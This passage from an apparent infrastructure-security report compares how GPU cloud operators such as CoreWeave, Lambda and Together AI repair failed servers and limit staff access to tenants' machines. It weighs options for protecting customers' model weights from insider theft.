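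| Automatic repair | Set repair steps, then replacement | Withdrawal from the scheduler, then unspecified repairs | Reboot, new virtual machine or move to another host, with or without the tenant's approval |
| Work for people | Technicians' tickets, weekly network inspections | Monitoring at all hours; no repair tasks listed | Some alerts, failed tests of new servers, removing hardware for return |
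| Staff access to customers' servers | Customer approval and a session log, according to SemiAnalysis | Not covered | Not covered, though Together AI records who approves each repair |

CoreWeave tests idle servers for 20 to 30 minutes at a time and stops as soon as a customer needs the GPUs. A server that spends weeks in one training job gets no such tests during that time, so CoreWeave has to rely on monitoring. It combines readings from the host's operating system with "out-of-band" readings, which don't depend on that system and should still be available after it crashes, when an engineer would otherwise be most tempted to log in.

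If the set repair steps fail, CoreWeave takes the server out of production and gives the customer another one. A server that needs the full series of tests takes about 48 hours to return. At Epoch AI's rate, a cluster with 10,000 GPUs has about five failures a day. Even if every failure led to the full tests, only about 10 of the cluster's 1,250 servers, or 0.8%, would be in testing at a time.

Nanos and colleagues also describe how CoreWeave controls staff access. Privileged access goes through Teleport, a gateway between engineers and servers. It includes customer approvals and limits by job role, and it logs each session down to the keystrokes. CoreWeave was also phasing out traditional SSH logins, which suggests that some remained in late 2025. The review doesn't explain which kinds of access need a customer's approval, or whether SemiAnalysis tested the arrangement itself. CoreWeave's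 own page on health checks, last updated in September 2026, doesn't cover staff logins.

CoreWeave also prevents management controllers from communicating with one another, and programs on a host from reaching the controller in their own server. Very large customers can get access to their own servers' controllers through a gateway that blocks access to all other controllers. For these customers, the operator may have little exclusive control beyond the hardware itself.

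Lambda's documentation has the least detail about what staff do. In its managed clusters, Lambda withdraws a server from the scheduler if it fails any check, and the harder tests can also trigger automatic repairs. Tenants can run the same kinds of tests themselves. Lambda doesn't specify what the repairs involve or when an engineer takes over. Its staff presumably have some administrative access, because they manage the cluster, and a customer with valuable model weights should ask how much.

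### Repairs that wait for the customer

Together AI documents its repairs in the most detail. According to its *Node Maintenance*, customers used to report a broken server to staff in a chat message or a support form. *Node repair* describes the current system, in which software recommends a repair and the customer decides how much of the repair happens without approval.

With "Approve before repair", the customer sees the alert and the suggested repair, and can choose a different one. With "Fully automatic", the software makes the repair without waiting for approval. The customer can also make only some repairs automatic, or exempt a server to inspect it. Together AI suggests starting with reboots, because most faults are temporary and a reboot keeps the data on the server's disks. Moving to another host or rebuilding the virtual machine destroys that data.

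In automatic mode, if two reboots within a week haven't fixed a fault, the software next creates a new virtual machine. After two such replacements, it moves the virtual machine to another host if enough spares are available. On clusters with more than ten servers, the software repairs at most 15% of the servers at once, so a false alarm can't take down the whole cluster.

Customers can also misuse the settings. One option stops the software from ever interrupting a running job, so a faulty server can stay in a long training run indefinitely. An account that starts in automatic mode with no saved waiting time can lose a server as soon as the software flags it, and the training job then loses all progress since its last checkpoint.

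The approvals cover repairs, not logins. Together AI's staff review some alerts that don't lead to an automatic recommendation, and they also investigate new servers that fail their tests. A new server hasn't joined the customer's cluster yet, so it should hold none of the customer's data. But an alert can come from a server that is training a model, and the documentation doesn't explain whether staff can log in to that server to investigate.

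### Three ways to restrict staff on ordinary servers

An operator without Amazon's hardware can still restrict its staff by letting them log in only to servers that have left the job and no longer hold any data. This is the safest option for the weights, and CoreWeave's 48-hour tests suggest that the extra time matters little. CoreWeave restarts a withdrawn server from a clean system before another tenant uses it. This protects the next tenant, but protecting the previous one requires wiping the server before the operator's own engineers log in.

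The main weakness is that some faults disappear when the job ends. The wipe also has to include the network card's own system, because reinstalling the host doesn't affect it.

The operator could instead let engineers log in to live servers for a limited time. An engineer asks for access to one server and gives a reason. Once the tenant approves, the engineer gets a credential that expires after, say, an hour, and a gateway records the session. This works for faults that appear only while the job is running, and nobody holds a permanent key that could be stolen.

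But an engineer who finds the credentials for the checkpoint storage could steal a model within an hour. Copying the 810 GB of Llama 3 405B's weights over a 10-gigabit connection would take 11 minutes, and the log would record the theft but not prevent it. The tenant could reduce the risk by limiting how much data can leave the server and having someone watch the session live.

Approvals also become less useful as they become more frequent. A tenant with 10,000 GPUs might get five requests a day, and whoever is on call at night may soon approve them without reading them. If software handles most repairs, the remaining requests should be rare enough to be read carefully.

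If the provider runs the gateway, its administrators may be able to bypass the approval. A bare-metal tenant has more control over access because it holds host root and can create a temporary account for the provider's engineer, then delete it.

An hour's wait for approval does little harm once a spare has replaced the failed server in the job. An operator that requires approvals therefore still needs software that can restart the job before approval arrives.

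The last option is to repair servers through the management controller alone, without anyone logging in to the host. Together AI already offers a power cycle of this kind on some hardware. It runs only if the customer has the whole physical server, since it would otherwise shut down other customers' virtual machines.

This option gives staff the least information, because the GPU driver's error codes and NVIDIA's thorough diagnostics both depend on the host. An operator would have to rely on the tenant's test results or replace more servers without knowing what was wrong.

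Staff could also misuse the management controller to read unencrypted disks. SemiAnalysis found that some providers leave their management networks open even to other customers. An operator that chooses this option should therefore let its staff order only a few fixed actions, such as a power cycle or a clean reinstallation, and limit direct access to the controllers to a very small group.
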